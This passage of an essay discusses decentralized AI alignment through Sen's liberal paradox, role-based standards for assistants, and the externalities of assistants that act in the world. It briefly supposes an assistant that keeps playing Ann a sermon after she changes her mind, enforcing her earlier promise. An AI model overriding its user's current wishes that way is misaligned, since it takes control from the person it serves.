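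Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a way to choose the bounds. They argue that an aligned AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, negotiated by the people with a stake in it, rather than satisfy one person's or everybody's preferences. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A personal assistant should promote its user's interests in a "circumscribed" way that avoids harming others, which they compare to Mill's harm principle. If an angry user wanted to hurt someone, a good assistant might try to talk the user out of it and might refuse to do the harm itself.

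Such a standard can lead to a different decision than a vote would. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that even if most users said they would enjoy a model that could generate copyrighted short stories, copyright holders might still have a veto, either out of respect for their claims or because everyone would prefer such a rule on reflection.

They also distinguish "welfare preferences", which concern only a person's own welfare, from preferences about what is best all things considered. For Ann and Ben, at least, Sen's conflict disappears if the Pareto principle applies only to welfare preferences. Ann is better off without the sermon and Ben is better off with it, so (0,1) is efficient by this measure. This has much the same effect as Sen's own solution.

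It is less clear what happens if the people with a stake in a system can't agree on standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say we could use the standards people *would* agree on, but somebody then has to work out what those are. They add that it is "no great loss" if everyone has a system aligned with their own goals, where those systems impose little on outsiders. They see the danger in large negative externalities, which can create situations resembling a Prisoner's Dilemma. I think this is the right dividing line. Ann and Ben's dispute is also a Prisoner's Dilemma, but only because each minds what the other hears, so it falls on the harmless side of that line.

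In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that aligning individual AI systems with their operators or users can't guarantee good results for society, because the goals of companies, markets and governments may also conflict with what people value. They also object to representing values as preference rankings, because rankings leave out people's reasons.

That objection applies to much of the discussion of Sen's theorem. Rankings alone couldn't distinguish Ann's distaste for the sermon from her fear of the video that reveals where she lives. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which represent reasons and shared norms as well as choices. They say this approach is still mostly theoretical and has few working examples. A system that knew Ann's reasons would still need a standard for deciding which reasons justify limiting what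 Ben's assistant does.

### The price of liberty

Supporters of decentralized alignment can accept Sen's theorem and admit that Ann and Ben would both prefer a different result. In their view, letting people run their own lives is worth some inefficiency. I find this convincing for assistants that only inform or entertain their users.

Assistants might even make such a deal easier to reach. Ann's assistant could find Ben's and propose that she listen while he abstains, which would save them an awkward conversation. Edelman and colleagues include "win-win negotiation systems" among the applications they have in mind. An assistant could also hold Ann to the deal by playing her the whole sermon. But if she changes her mind halfway through, an assistant that keeps playing it is enforcing her earlier promise against her current wishes, which makes it less directly aligned with her at that moment.

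The argument about liberty is much weaker for assistants that act in the world. Suppose 1,000 people are competing for 100 jobs, nobody can get more than one, and employers choose at random among the applications. If everyone's assistant sends ten applications, each person has a 10% chance of a job. If only Ruth's assistant sends twenty, her chance rises to about 19%, and everyone else's falls slightly. The other assistants have the same reason to send more. Once they have all doubled their applications, everyone's chance is back to 10%, and employers have twice as many applications to read.

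Every assistant in this example does exactly what its user wants, and nobody has a nosy preference. Ruth doesn't care what Tom's assistant writes, only whether she gets a job. Ignoring every preference about other people's affairs, as Sen's solution allows, wouldn't change the result. Showing that people's preferences never form one of Sen's cycles wouldn't help either. The applicants need something like a limit on applications, which none of them can impose alone.

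The leaked exam answers had the same structure, so feeds can cause this kind of problem too. But a feed harms other people mainly through what its readers do afterwards, or through the data and reposts they leave behind. An assistant can write the letter, make the booking or place the trade itself, and can do so thousands of times. That should make material externalities larger and more frequent, although how much larger depends on what people let their assistants do.

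### Where assistants differ from feeds

Parikh suggests picturing the personal choices Sen had in mind as if each person had a separate world and could change only their own. Muting someone comes close to this, as does asking an assistant to explain a poem. Asking it to get the last table at a restaurant doesn't, because that changes another customer's world too. The sermon example therefore fits an assistant that only talks to its user better than one that also acts for them.

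Users also have less control over an assistant than over a mute. When Ann mutes Ben, the software hides his posts and does nothing else. But an assistant is useful only if it has some discretion, as Korinek and Balwit emphasize. Ann has to know what she wants and convey it correctly, and the assistant has to turn it into the right actions. Something can go wrong at each step. If she asks her assistant to "deal with" Ben's complaints about her fence, it might write him a friendly note or threaten to sue, and Ann may not have chosen which.

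In one respect, assistants should make people less dependent on one another's choices. The 27 history fans who remained after the others left got worse posts because they were too small an audience to reward better ones. An assistant can easily write about local history for a single reader, though it still depends on research that somebody has done.

But conversations with assistants are usually private, which makes some harms harder to discover. If someone posts that Ines puts rat poison in her bread, she or a friend may see the post, reply to it and report it. If assistants tell her customers the same thing one at a time, there is no post to report, and she may notice only that fewer people come in.

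Much also depends on how separate the assistants are. If a company offers one underlying model with personal settings, it can still forbid certain actions for all users, much as platforms remove some posts from every feed before they personalize the rest. If people run separate models on their own computers, no company can do this. When a post called for an attack on Ines, a platform could protect her by removing it. With separate models, her safety depends on the assistants of the ten people in 1,000 who might hurt her, no matter how careful the other 990 make theirs.
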